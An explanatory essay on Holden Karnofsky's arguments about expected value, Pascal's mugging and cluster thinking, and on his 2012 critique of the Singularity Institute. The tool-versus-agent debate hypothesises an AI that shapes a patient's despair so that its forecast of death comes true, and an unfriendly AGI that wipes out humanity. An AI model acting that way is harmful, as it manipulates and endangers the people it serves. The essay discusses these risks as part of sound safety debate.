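# Karnofsky on sequence thinking, cluster thinking and astronomical-stakes arguments for AI risk

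## Astronomical stakes and Karnofsky's first objections, 2003 to 2012

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, an American organisation that investigates charities and recommends those where it expects donations to do the most good. In 2014 he published an essay comparing two ways of making decisions. Someone who uses sequence thinking makes a best guess on each question in a chain and accepts the conclusion those guesses lead to. Someone who uses cluster thinking weighs the conclusions of several perspectives and limits the influence of any uncertain one. Karnofsky leaned towards cluster thinking. A few years later he made the risks of advanced AI a priority, and it is not obvious that this is consistent with that leaning.

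The essay came out of an older dispute about expected value, the sum of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so someone who maximises expected value prefers it to saving 50 people for certain. Most people can accept that, but the rule becomes troubling when probabilities are tiny, because someone who follows it will prefer any chance above zero to a certain benefit if the possible outcome is large enough.

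### The astronomical-stakes argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives are at stake in settling space. He started from the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and supposed that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from each. If simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, every century of delay in settling those stars prevents about 10³⁸ human lives, or 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, the calculation can instead assume ten billion biological humans per star, and the loss still exceeds ten trillion lives a second.

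Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, matters far more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today could probably change the date of settlement by decades at most. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than avoiding a delay of that length. He thought a utilitarian who counts possible people equally with living ones could reduce the whole theory to "Minimize existential risk!" The conclusion doesn't follow for someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway and who doubts that anyone now alive will live to see space settled. For that person, extinction is a very large disaster comparable to world poverty, and the best cause depends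 on where one can actually help.

An astronomical-stakes argument goes further, giving an action priority because so many future lives depend on it that even a very small chance of success outweighs everything else. (The phrase "astronomical waste" is often used for this too, though *Astronomical waste*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry, uses "astronomical stakes" for what would be lost through extinction.) Bostrom had compared safety with speed and never estimated what a donation to any particular group would buy; donors supplied that part. By 2011 Karnofsky had met many people who held that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, since any imaginable probability of success would be enough.

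The standard objection is Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI, devised this thought experiment, and Bostrom later retold it. A stranger claims, without evidence, to have magic powers and threatens to harm N people unless you give him $10. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at p. The expected harm of refusing is then p × N, and since the stranger can pick N after hearing p, he can always make refusal look worse than losing $10. Nearly everyone agrees that you should keep the money, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

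### Karnofsky's 2011 answer

In August 2011, Karnofsky criticized a habit he called "explicit expected value" in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*, a post on GiveWell's blog. People with this habit multiplied some rough guesses together, checked that the result seemed as likely to be too low as too high, and then acted on it as if it were a measurement. The habit was common outside arguments about extinction. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective giving, had argued that the charity Deworm the World was worth recommending even if a quarter of its budget achieved nothing, because published figures put deworming at $3.40 per year of healthy life. Karnofsky asked how much anyone should trust the $3.40 estimate.

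His clearest example is about restaurants. A new restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Raw averages rank the new one higher, which hardly anyone would accept. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem with beers by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 before working out its score. Under that formula, the new restaurant gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, about 3.97, and the older one gets 4.70. The imaginary reviews stand in for a prior, which is what one believes about a quantity before seeing an estimate of it. A Bayesian adjustment moves the estimate towards the prior, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is.

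Charities don't come with a count of reviews. So Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, then a young physicist and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to work out the general case. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the estimate e carries a random error with standard deviation s. The best guess after seeing the estimate is

(m/σ² + e/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

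The adjusted estimate averages the prior mean and the original estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate e with standard error s becomes e/(1 + s²), so an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 becomes 5.

The mugger claims a value of X, and the claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky set the error to X as well. Substituting X for both e and s gives X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X when X is large. This value falls as X rises above 1, so beyond that point the mugger should get less the more he promises. A claim of 10 is worth 10/101, or about 0.099, and a claim of 100 is worth 100/10,001, or about 0.01.

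People usually discount such an offer by a fixed factor. Someone who says "I'm 99.99% sure this is nonsense" sounds very cautious but still values the offer at X/10,000, which is enormous if X is large enough. Karnofsky's discount grows with the size of the claim, so raising X cannot overcome it.

It grows because he let the error grow. Hold the error fixed at s and the formula gives X/(1 + s²), which rises with X for ever:

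| Claim X | Value if the error equals X | Value if the error stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.9 |

The tipping point lies in between, where the error grows with the square root of the claim. Bigger claims still raise the adjusted estimate if the error grows more slowly than that, but eventually lower it if the error grows faster. So the result depends on an assumption about where big numbers come from. The assumption seems right for the mugger, who made X up. It is also fair for a figure that comes from multiplying several guesses, which is likely to be wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed amount.

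But errors of that kind belong on a logarithmic scale, where the result changes again. Karnofsky wrote that his analysis carries over if one applies it to logarithms, and it does in the sense that shaky estimates shrink. Suppose the prior spans one order of magnitude and the estimate is typically off by two. A claim of 10¹⁰ then shrinks to a typical value of 10², and a claim of 10²⁰ to 10⁴, so the larger claim still comes out ahead. The order reverses only if the estimate gets less reliable, even in proportional terms, as the claim gets bigger.

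None of this would have troubled Karnofsky much, because he trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He doubted that anyone could write down a sensible prior for charities. Instead, he proposed asking for more evidence when someone asks more of you and being slow to accept arguments that conflict with common sense. He also gave extra weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, which is close to what his 2014 essay would call cluster thinking. GiveWell's experience supported his caution, since the more closely it examined cost-effectiveness estimates, the more unwarranted optimism it found. In a follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he pointed to major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) connects his argument with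 the optimizer's curse, an effect that is real whatever one thinks of Pascal's mugging. When many options have noisy estimates, the estimate for whichever looks best tends to be too high.

### What the critics said about the formula

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of Giving What We Can, replied in the comments the next day. He agreed that estimates should move towards a prior, but he thought Karnofsky had confused the rule "choose the highest expected value" with the question of how to calculate it, and that the post addressed only the calculation. Karnofsky accepted this. Amodei thought this undersold Karnofsky's point. He took Karnofsky to mean that maximising expected value may be a fine goal but a bad working method, much as simulating every particle on Earth could in principle explain the Second World War but would be impractical. On that reading, which seems the best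 one, the disagreement is about how people reason well in practice.

Ord also objected, more fundamentally, that a bell curve is the wrong prior for Pascal's mugging. Even in global health, he said, the logarithmic version fails at both ends, because some programmes do harm and others save so much money that their cost-effectiveness has no upper limit. Karnofsky answered that the curve was a more reasonable approximation than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument did not need it. That may be true of his general preference for solid evidence, but his claim that bigger promises deserve less weight does need something like a bell curve. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, a later Effective Altruism Forum post, made the related point that such adjustments matter only when the real differences between options are about as large as the noise. They would therefore matter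 little if a few options were vastly better than the rest.

The most thorough reply came from Steven Kaas, with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, asked how sceptical a prior must be before a competent existential-risk charity becomes a poor use of money. He treated the charity as an all-or-nothing bet. Anna Salamon of the institute had estimated that AI risk research saved about eight present-day lives per dollar in expectation, while good international aid saved one per $1,000. Even without counting future people, aid would be the better choice only if a donor put the chance that Salamon was right below about 1 in 10,000.

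Karnofsky's bell curve all but rules out high values before any evidence arrives. Ten standard deviations above the mean, the curve is about 10²² times lower than at its peak. Kaas thought nobody could justify that much certainty. He cited the researcher Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A bell curve would make a gap that large nearly impossible. Asteroid tracking is also hard to reconcile with the curve. For about $100 million, astronomers ruled out an imminent impact of the size that killed the dinosaurs. Kaas estimated that this saved present-day lives at roughly $10,000 each, and that it also saved a small fraction of humanity's whole future.

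He is persuasive about the bell curve but less so about AI. The figure of eight lives per dollar is itself a product of rough guesses, and Kaas acknowledged that it might be too high by a few orders of magnitude. If it is a thousand times too high, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8, and ordinary doubt is enough to defeat the case. Restoring the case requires counting future people again, which revives the original dispute.

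Kaas also tried priors with fatter tails. In one of them, the chance that an intervention saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it saves at least 100,000 is 1 in a million. The larger impact is a hundred times as valuable but a thousand times less likely, so its expected value is initially a tenth that of the smaller one, and moderately good evidence could close that gap. Karnofsky had said that the crucial question was whether the probability of a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. Kaas's example shows that even a prior that meets this condition may do little to rule out claims of very large impact.

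Karnofsky agreed with the title. He wrote that the adjustment defeats the case for a charity with no strong argument beyond the size of the stakes, but that he had never meant it to defeat the case for the whole field. His prior concerned how much better one action can be than another, he added, and did not rule out an enormous future. Helping a poor family might also have effects that reach the distant future, so a donor who compares a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives with an even chance of saving one may have undervalued the second option. Kaas had already considered this and found it implausible that saving lives in poor countries would also be the best way to make humanity safe. But Karnofsky's argument required only that aid have some small effect on the far future. The gap between the two causes would then no longer be astronomical, and donors would need evidence to judge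 its size.

A decade later, Jeffrey Sanford Russell returned to the puzzle in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a dialogue in which a friend advises Pascal to plan for his own mistakes about tiny probabilities. Suppose Pascal expects the probability that a mugger is honest to be about 1 in 10¹⁶, give or take two orders of magnitude, and knows that his on-the-spot estimates are typically off by three. If he estimates 1 in 10¹² for a particular mugger, he should divide the expected value he calculates by 225. That protects him from an offer of a hundredfold return but not from a thousandfold one. More strangely, if a mugger seems unusually shifty and Pascal estimates 1 in 10²⁰, he should scale the offer up by a factor of about 1,500, since he has probably been too harsh.

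The discount is always finite, so a large enough prize always outweighs it. This case belongs in the fixed-error column of the table because Pascal's mistakes concern the probability and don't get worse as the mugger raises the prize. Russell concluded that allowing for error helps with the practical problem of donors who overrate long shots, but doesn't help solve the theoretical puzzle. That conclusion is roughly right for Karnofsky's post too.

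### The 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

Readers kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. The institute thought someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more capable than humans in every relevant way. It believed such a machine would reshape the world to suit its goals, and would probably wipe out humanity unless those goals were "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want. The institute therefore wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness beforehand. Karnofsky would not recommend the institute, and he explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted in May 2012 on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters.

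One of Karnofsky's three main objections was that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched one on, even if it believed its argument for the design was airtight and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked that argument. He reasoned that cryptographers have decades of practice at proving systems secure and still find that they proved the wrong thing, and that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the number.

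Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it for the driver, who decides what to do, whereas an agent works out the best action and carries it out. He expected AGI to run as a tool because nearly all software did, and he thought a tool could help people design a safe agent by experiment. In his view, the institute was promoting the more dangerous approach by assuming an agent from the start.

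Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario depended on many separate things going a particular way. Specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless, as if someone had tried to design Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

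These two estimates alone do not defeat the case for the institute. Each leaves a probability of at most 10%, and multiplying the two gives up to 1%, which is far above anything in Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore depended on further objections. He expected that the institute's work, if it had any effect, would raise the risk of extinction. He also doubted the organisation itself, which had few impressive endorsements, had achieved little relative to its ambitions, and had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of a year's budget.

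Supporters often told Karnofsky that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and referred readers to his 2011 posts. He added that the institute's leading figures also rejected the argument. Yudkowsky certainly did, and Scott Alexander later wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex that people worried about AI neither depend on the argument nor use it very often.

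By 2012 Karnofsky and the institute agreed on the size of the stakes, and his critique disputed a particular plan and the people behind it. Years before he changed his mind about AI, he called reducing global catastrophic risks, including human extinction, a relatively high-potential cause and planned to investigate it. He suggested that committed donors set money aside for better organisations in the field. He also wrote that he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to invest in if the only doubts had been the familiar ones, such as whether AGI was near or would be so powerful.

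### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, conceded that the objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. Under Karnofsky's post he listed what had changed since September 2011, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and regular checks on the bank accounts, and said much of it came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. In his full response, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), published that July, he argued that the objection about Friendly AI reduced to the one about tools, since the danger of one design matters only if a safer one exists. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that even if tools proved no safer, people might later find safer approaches, perhaps with the help of technology that did not yet exist.

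Yudkowsky (2012) answered the tool argument in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, arguing that "just show me the plan" sounds safe in English but not when spelled out as a program. No program can examine every possible plan, so it must search selectively, and its users would not fully understand which plans the search favours. Nor can a human check a plan that rests on billions of steps. An AI that scores its answers by how accurately the user then predicts events could tell a patient that death is certain, and the prediction would come true if the patient despaired and committed suicide. Building a safe tool would therefore take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He added that most software, from engine controls to high-frequency trading, already acts without asking anyone, because the drawbacks of human approval usually outweigh the benefits.

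Karnofsky tried to make his proposal precise with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it, answer questions about it and do nothing else. Yudkowsky, who had the stronger technical argument, replied that AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory inputs. Its internal models could describe the world in terms no programmer would recognise, so nobody yet knew how to give it goals about the outside world, let alone get a readable printout.

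The chatbots of the early 2020s were rather like the tool AIs Karnofsky had described. They were broadly capable and mostly answered questions. Developers have since turned the same models into agents that browse, buy things and write software with little supervision, so his expectation that AI would stay in tool mode has not held up. His point that a system which only advises is easier to check still applies.

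Yudkowsky was equally unimpressed by Karnofsky's estimate of a 90% chance of catastrophe. He argued that human values are complicated but only finitely so, and asked what Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would all miss. The question is fair, since Karnofsky had spent the previous year warning people about confident numbers with little support. Karnofsky could answer that his figure only expressed distrust of an untested plan, but then giving a number adds no further reason to expect catastrophe.

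When he wrote back to both men, Karnofsky said he did not accept that the loss from an existential catastrophe is so enormous that reducing the risk should dominate every impartial decision. He also did not accept that the institute needed only to compare well with other groups working on AI, because he wanted to judge it against every organisation asking for donations. He complained that Muehlhauser's case for AI covered how much good success would do but not how likely a donor was to bring it about. He suspected that these disagreements came from deep differences of worldview, connected with Pascal's mugging, and said he would probably write more about them.

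## The 2014 essay: one chain of reasoning or many perspectives

In June 2014 Karnofsky published *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, a long, abstract GiveWell post defending how the organisation compared charities. GiveWell had begun to look at causes as different as malaria nets, climate research and the abuse of animals on factory farms. It scored options on several criteria, roughly from poor to excellent, and preferred those that did well on more than one. People who wanted to measure all good in a single unit found this odd, because an enormous score on one criterion could not make up for weakness on the others.

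### The same facts weighed in two ways

Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that funds basic research to improve the odds that humanity eventually settles space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar. For vaccination, that means dividing the fall in a child's risk of death by the cost of a vaccination. For space research, it means multiplying the improvement in the odds of settlement by the number of lives settlement is worth, then dividing by the budget. The sequence thinker then discounts both estimates:

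| Reason for the discount | Vaccination charity | Space charity |
|---|---|---|
| Costs understated or evidence overstated | 50% | none |
| Speculative calculation | none | 95% |
| Doubts about the organisation's competence | 50% | 75% |
| Experts prefer the vaccination charity | none | 80% |
| Charities like the vaccination one have a better record | none | 95% |
| Share of the original estimate that remains | 1/4 | 1/8,000 |

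Even after these heavy discounts, the space charity ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's. An estimate that uses Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives far exceeds that threshold.

A cluster thinker does the same calculations and treats the results as one perspective among several. The vaccination estimate is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts heavily. The space charity's higher estimate counts only slightly in its favour because it is so uncertain. Expert opinion, the strength of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour vaccination, and Karnofsky had a fair amount of confidence in each. The cluster thinker therefore chooses the vaccination charity, without having to decide how likely space settlement is or what it would be worth.

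Both styles use expected-value estimates and consider expert opinion. Sequence thinking accounts for expert opinion by dividing the space charity's estimate by five, but the charity can still come out ahead if the estimate is large enough. In cluster thinking, expert opinion counts separately, so a large estimate can't cancel it. Karnofsky called this sandboxing, meaning that an uncertain perspective is kept from carrying much weight, however large the stakes would be if it were right. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

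You can sandbox a conclusion without thinking it improbable. For example, you can think humanity will quite likely settle space and still give little weight to a calculation of what one charity contributes to that. The weight depends on robustness, meaning how likely the conclusion is to survive more information, more perspectives and better reasoning. Karnofsky usually also applied regression to normality, which means that an argument needs more robust support the stranger its practical implications are. If an expected-value calculation is robust enough, as in some engineering, it settles the decision in both sequence and cluster thinking.

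Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried in the comments on the essay that this puts too much emphasis on certainty. He argued that a perspective suggesting an action might cause a nuclear meltdown should outweigh any number of confident observations about rudeness or company policy. Karnofsky replied that certainty only limits how much a perspective can count. Extremely uncertain arguments can matter a little, moderately certain ones can matter a lot if the stakes are high, and highly certain ones can matter overwhelmingly. This position is more sensible than the animal-welfare example suggests, but vaguer. Karnofsky admitted that he had not defined robustness precisely, and without a way to measure it, two cluster thinkers can disagree about how certain an argument is.

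Carl Shulman disagreed with Karnofsky about why estimates for different causes differ by many orders of magnitude. He thought the usual reason was that people count the largest possible gains, such as effects on future generations, for one cause and not for another. If they made the best case for every cause, he argued, the leading options would not be ten orders of magnitude apart. Karnofsky agreed that the gap would shrink, but thought the comparison would still depend on guesses about things such as the indirect effects of malaria nets. He added that cluster thinking had made him sceptical of huge differences before he knew about such effects.

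### Why he trusted cluster thinking with decisions

Karnofsky's first argument was that one bad number can make the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing a body after death in the hope of reviving it) to be worthwhile, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplying these gives between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the ten should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer is at least 50,000 times too high. Errors in the probabilities mostly make the answer too high, because an estimate of 50% can be too low by at most a factor of two but too high by any factor. However, the estimated value of success can be too low by any factor, and a plan may work by a route nobody listed, so the argument doesn't show that every long calculation is too optimistic.

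He also pointed out that good forecasting systems in finance, software and politics generally combine several models and limit the influence of any that contradicts the rest. If one component's answer differed from the others by a factor of 10¹⁰, a programmer would suspect a coding error. The success of these systems is good evidence for using this method on questions that forecasters can check repeatedly, but weaker evidence for using it to compare charities. Election models all estimate the same result, whereas "this charity is better run" and "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important" are not estimates of one quantity. Karnofsky accepted that giving those two claims equal weight looks strange.

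His argument from impaired judgement is better. Suppose you are drunk and have just worked out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. You could discount the conclusion because you are drunk, but you would be choosing the discount while drunk. It is safer to set an absolute limit on how much a strange argument can influence you. Karnofsky thought nearly everyone should apply some of this caution even when sober, though less of it if they really reason better than other people. The limit depends on having a safe default, such as not jumping, and carrying on as normal may not be safe when there is a new danger.

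Karnofsky argued that violent fanatics sometimes let one overriding goal justify acts that strongly violate many other principles, and that worse means should require a more robust case for the ends. That seems right, but a donation to space research harms nobody, so the rule does little to help choose between his two charities. He also conceded that respect for what is normal can lead people to conform to terrible beliefs.

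The argument that matters most for very large stakes concerns unknown unknowns. Karnofsky expected most of the good a donation does to come from effects he hadn't thought of, which no list of outcomes and probabilities can include. He believed people could still use outside views to predict these effects. He wrote that following common-sense morality often has unexpectedly good results, and that expert opinion is often a guide to what the arguments he had missed would support. He offered no data for either claim.

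### What sequence thinking is good for

Karnofsky nonetheless thought the world had a greater shortage of sequence thinking than of cluster thinking. In his view, most people stick too closely to what is normal. Following an explicit chain of reasoning shows where an idea leads when people set convention aside, and it lets others inspect the steps. He thought GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates had probably done more good by making its staff clarify their views than by ranking charities. He had also noticed that people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply than cluster thinkers, who often start with reasonable beliefs but improve less with study.

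Karnofsky had himself made the mistake of resisting ideas that looked to him like naive chains of logic. These included the case for giving in poor countries rather than rich ones, the potential gains from letting workers migrate, and the views on the worst global catastrophic risks held by people focused on the long-term future. By 2014 he regarded all three as extremely important and thought he had underestimated the research behind them. He told readers that finding no flaw in an argument was not enough to change his mind, but that he would give it more weight if someone made its uncertain steps less uncertain or reached the same conclusion in an unrelated way.

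His compromise was to use sequence thinking to explore and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He made an exception for promising new ideas, which he thought were worth backing even if they were probably flawed, as long as the people involved would keep testing and improving them and the bet didn't crowd out better ones. GiveWell had started that way. Someone who influences a lot of money could also support several causes at once, even if the assumptions behind them conflict. He later developed this idea as worldview diversification.

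Cluster thinkers are hard to argue with, though. Karnofsky had noticed that intelligent people sometimes defend a view with one unconvincing reason because they cannot list everything they are weighing. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, replied that this looks very similar to rationalisation, where someone who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistook one for the other, in both directions, and gave such views intermediate weight while he made up his mind. Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. Someone with ten arguments can lose one and still feel safe with nine, so he thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the rest whenever one fails. Karnofsky agreed that the danger was real.

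### The companion model

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) tried to express the same ideas mathematically, while warning that his model might be badly flawed. He began with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business you know little about goes public, and your best cautious estimate of the chance of that is 50%. Both bets have an expected value of $50, but he thought the coin calculation should carry more weight.

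Suppose you judge an action with several models. Model i gives an expected value eᵢ, and uᵢ is the standard deviation of the answers it might give if you improved it. If those uncertainties follow bell curves and are uncorrelated, the combined estimate is

Σ(eᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²)

This is the 2011 formula extended to any number of models, with the prior as one of them. Suppose your record as an investor suggests you lose $20 on a typical bet, give or take $20. If the coin calculation is accurate to within $1, the combined estimate is a gain of $49.83, and you should take the bet. If the business calculation could be off by $100, the combined estimate is a loss of about $17, and you should refuse.

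Karnofsky's main target was a line of reasoning he believed he had seen people use. Someone claims that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives. You feel too unsure to put the probability below one in a million, so you multiply and conclude that the donation saves at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. You end up certain that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable because you were confused about the claim. The one-in-a-million minimum also fails as a general rule, because if you applied it to two million claims of which at most one can be true, their probabilities would add up to at least 2, and they can't add up to more than 1.

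Karnofsky wanted people to recognise that the estimate contained almost no information. He was not asking them to lower the probability, although some readers of his earlier posts had thought so. If the true figure could be anywhere from nearly zero to 10⁴⁹ lives, with each order of magnitude about equally likely, then combining the estimate with your existing beliefs about donations barely changes them. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but he would refuse a stranger in the street who offered the same thing.

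Beckstead tested the formula on two models, one giving 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and the other 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The combined estimate is

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11/0.0101 ≈ 1,089

Beckstead thought the answer should be much closer to 10,000, since the model that gives 10,000 all but rules out anything near 1,000. Karnofsky found 1,089 reasonable because the model that gives 1,000 has much less uncertainty. He thought the result looked odd because the two ranges overlap so little. But 1,089 is almost nine standard deviations from 1,000 and 89 from 10,000, so it is practically impossible under either model. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had a better explanation. He pointed out that when two models with such narrow ranges disagree this much, one of them is badly wrong, and it makes no sense to average them as if both were off only by chance.

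Beckstead asked why Karnofsky hadn't weighted each model by the probability that it is correct. With equal probabilities, his example gives 5,500. The choice of method matters far more when the stakes are astronomical, because a model that estimates a benefit of 10⁴⁴ lives adds 10⁴² to the total even if it has only a 1% chance of being correct. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same arithmetic to argue that a 99% chance of low stakes lowers expected value surprisingly little.

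Karnofsky agreed that probabilities are the right weights when exactly one of the models is true, but said his own models were different ways of looking at one question. That description fits expert opinion and a charity's track record well, but not whether humanity will settle space, which will either happen or not. Cotton-Barratt thought neither view of the models could be quite right, since no model is entirely accurate and models often share information.

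Cotton-Barratt also found that Karnofsky's worked example presented medians as expected values. Karnofsky had chosen extremely fat-tailed distributions so that nobody could attribute his result to thin tails. These produced absurd averages, and his most optimistic model had a median of 22,545 but a mean of about 156 billion. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and published both sets of figures. Combining the optimistic model with two more modest ones gave a median of 961 and a mean of 5,289. When he made the optimistic model more extreme and less certain, the combined median became 896 and the mean 5,310. Cotton-Barratt thought this change had more than doubled the mean, but he appears to have looked at the result for a more robust model, so the example still holds when means are used.

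His other, more damaging technical objection was to Karnofsky's claim that a sufficiently vague model always has a negligible effect. Under one of the methods Karnofsky recommended, which takes the geometric mean of the probability distributions, a vague model can fatten the tail of a sensible one and raise its average without limit. Jacob Steinhardt, who had worked on the essay's model, conceded the point and said they had switched methods without updating the paragraph. Karnofsky said the essay's model only illustrated his thinking and was poorly suited to making decisions.

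Nor did he think it settled where to donate. He wrote that his comments on uncertainty could not, by themselves, rule out giving to a charity that works to prevent human extinction. Someone who has got to know the people and the issues well enough can be justified in supporting a project with a very small estimated chance of success. (MIRI asked him to add that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk.)

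### The price of a cap

Robert Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave an example of how limiting the weight of large stakes can go wrong. People who think the solar system is all there is give a space charity the highest mark for potential impact, five out of five, but still rank it below a charity that helps people now. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. The space charity's mark can't go any higher, so the ranking stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails where the stakes are highest, so it may do worse on average.

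Karnofsky answered that an ideal reasoner could well respond to the discovery this way. He added that sequence thinking leads to clearly irrational choices, which is worse than being wrong most of the time. In his model, he is right if the charity's effect might be practically nothing, because 10²² times nothing is still nothing. If people have good reason to think the charity has at least some small effect, the discovery raises even the lowest plausible estimate, and ignoring it becomes hard to defend.

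*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) later showed that the problem is more general. In its example, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability that the ticket works by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

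All three possible responses are unattractive. The first is to accept a reckless theory, under which it is right to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast enough. The second is to accept a timid theory, under which we should refuse a swap somewhere along the way, however large the prize grows. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

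Timidity has some strange consequences. If value has an upper limit, wonderful events in remote galaxies could leave so little room for improvement that helping hundreds of millions of poor people would hardly matter. Near the limit, a timid theory can also rank a coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and an hour of misery above one between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery. Timid theories can even favor long shots. Suppose historians in a utopia cannot quite rule out a horrific past. A theory with an upper limit may rank an act that helps a few people, and only if the horrors were real, above one that almost certainly helps everyone. Recklessness has drawbacks too, such as ranking any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite good.

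Karnofsky's willingness to pay for a reliable 10/N chance is close to reckless, but sandboxing makes him timid about shaky probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas give this distinction some support. They suggest that long shots may seem foolish partly because real ones raise doubts about the evidence or suspicions of a trick, and that recklessness might be reasonable without such doubts. But the devil could multiply the prize at every swap while making the evidence for it slightly less reliable. At some point a cluster thinker would have to turn down a vast improvement because of a barely noticeable loss of robustness.

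### Later use and criticism

GiveWell still defends the approach. Noah Haber and other critics had urged it to model uncertainty explicitly, and Haber wanted it to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of possible results. In December 2023, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* rejected that rule and kept using best guesses. Staff wrote that they wanted to spend more time on perspectives outside the models, such as expert opinion and whether they trust a charity's management. They called this "cluster-style thinking" and repeated the 2014 arguments about forecasting and unknown unknowns. They had also spoken to decision-makers in finance and philanthropy, none of whom would rely entirely on a quantitative model.

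GiveWell's practice is more mixed than the label suggests. Cost-effectiveness remains its most important perspective, and it guards against error mainly by adjusting individual inputs. For instance, it cuts the measured effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87%. Karnofsky's essay described that kind of adjustment as the way sequence thinkers handle uncertainty. GiveWell also admitted having no settled way to apply outside perspectives consistently. Its choices seldom test the cap on large stakes, since it usually compares programmes whose estimates differ by far less than a factor of 2,000.

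Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has challenged the argument about unknown unknowns. He questions whether common-sense rules, even if they work well in everyday life, would work for actions meant to influence the very distant future. He is also sceptical of regression to normality, and thinks Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging still relies on estimates that are too precise. He prefers ranges of probability where the evidence doesn't justify a single figure, and concludes that people who care about all consequences, however distant, should often suspend judgement about which action is better.

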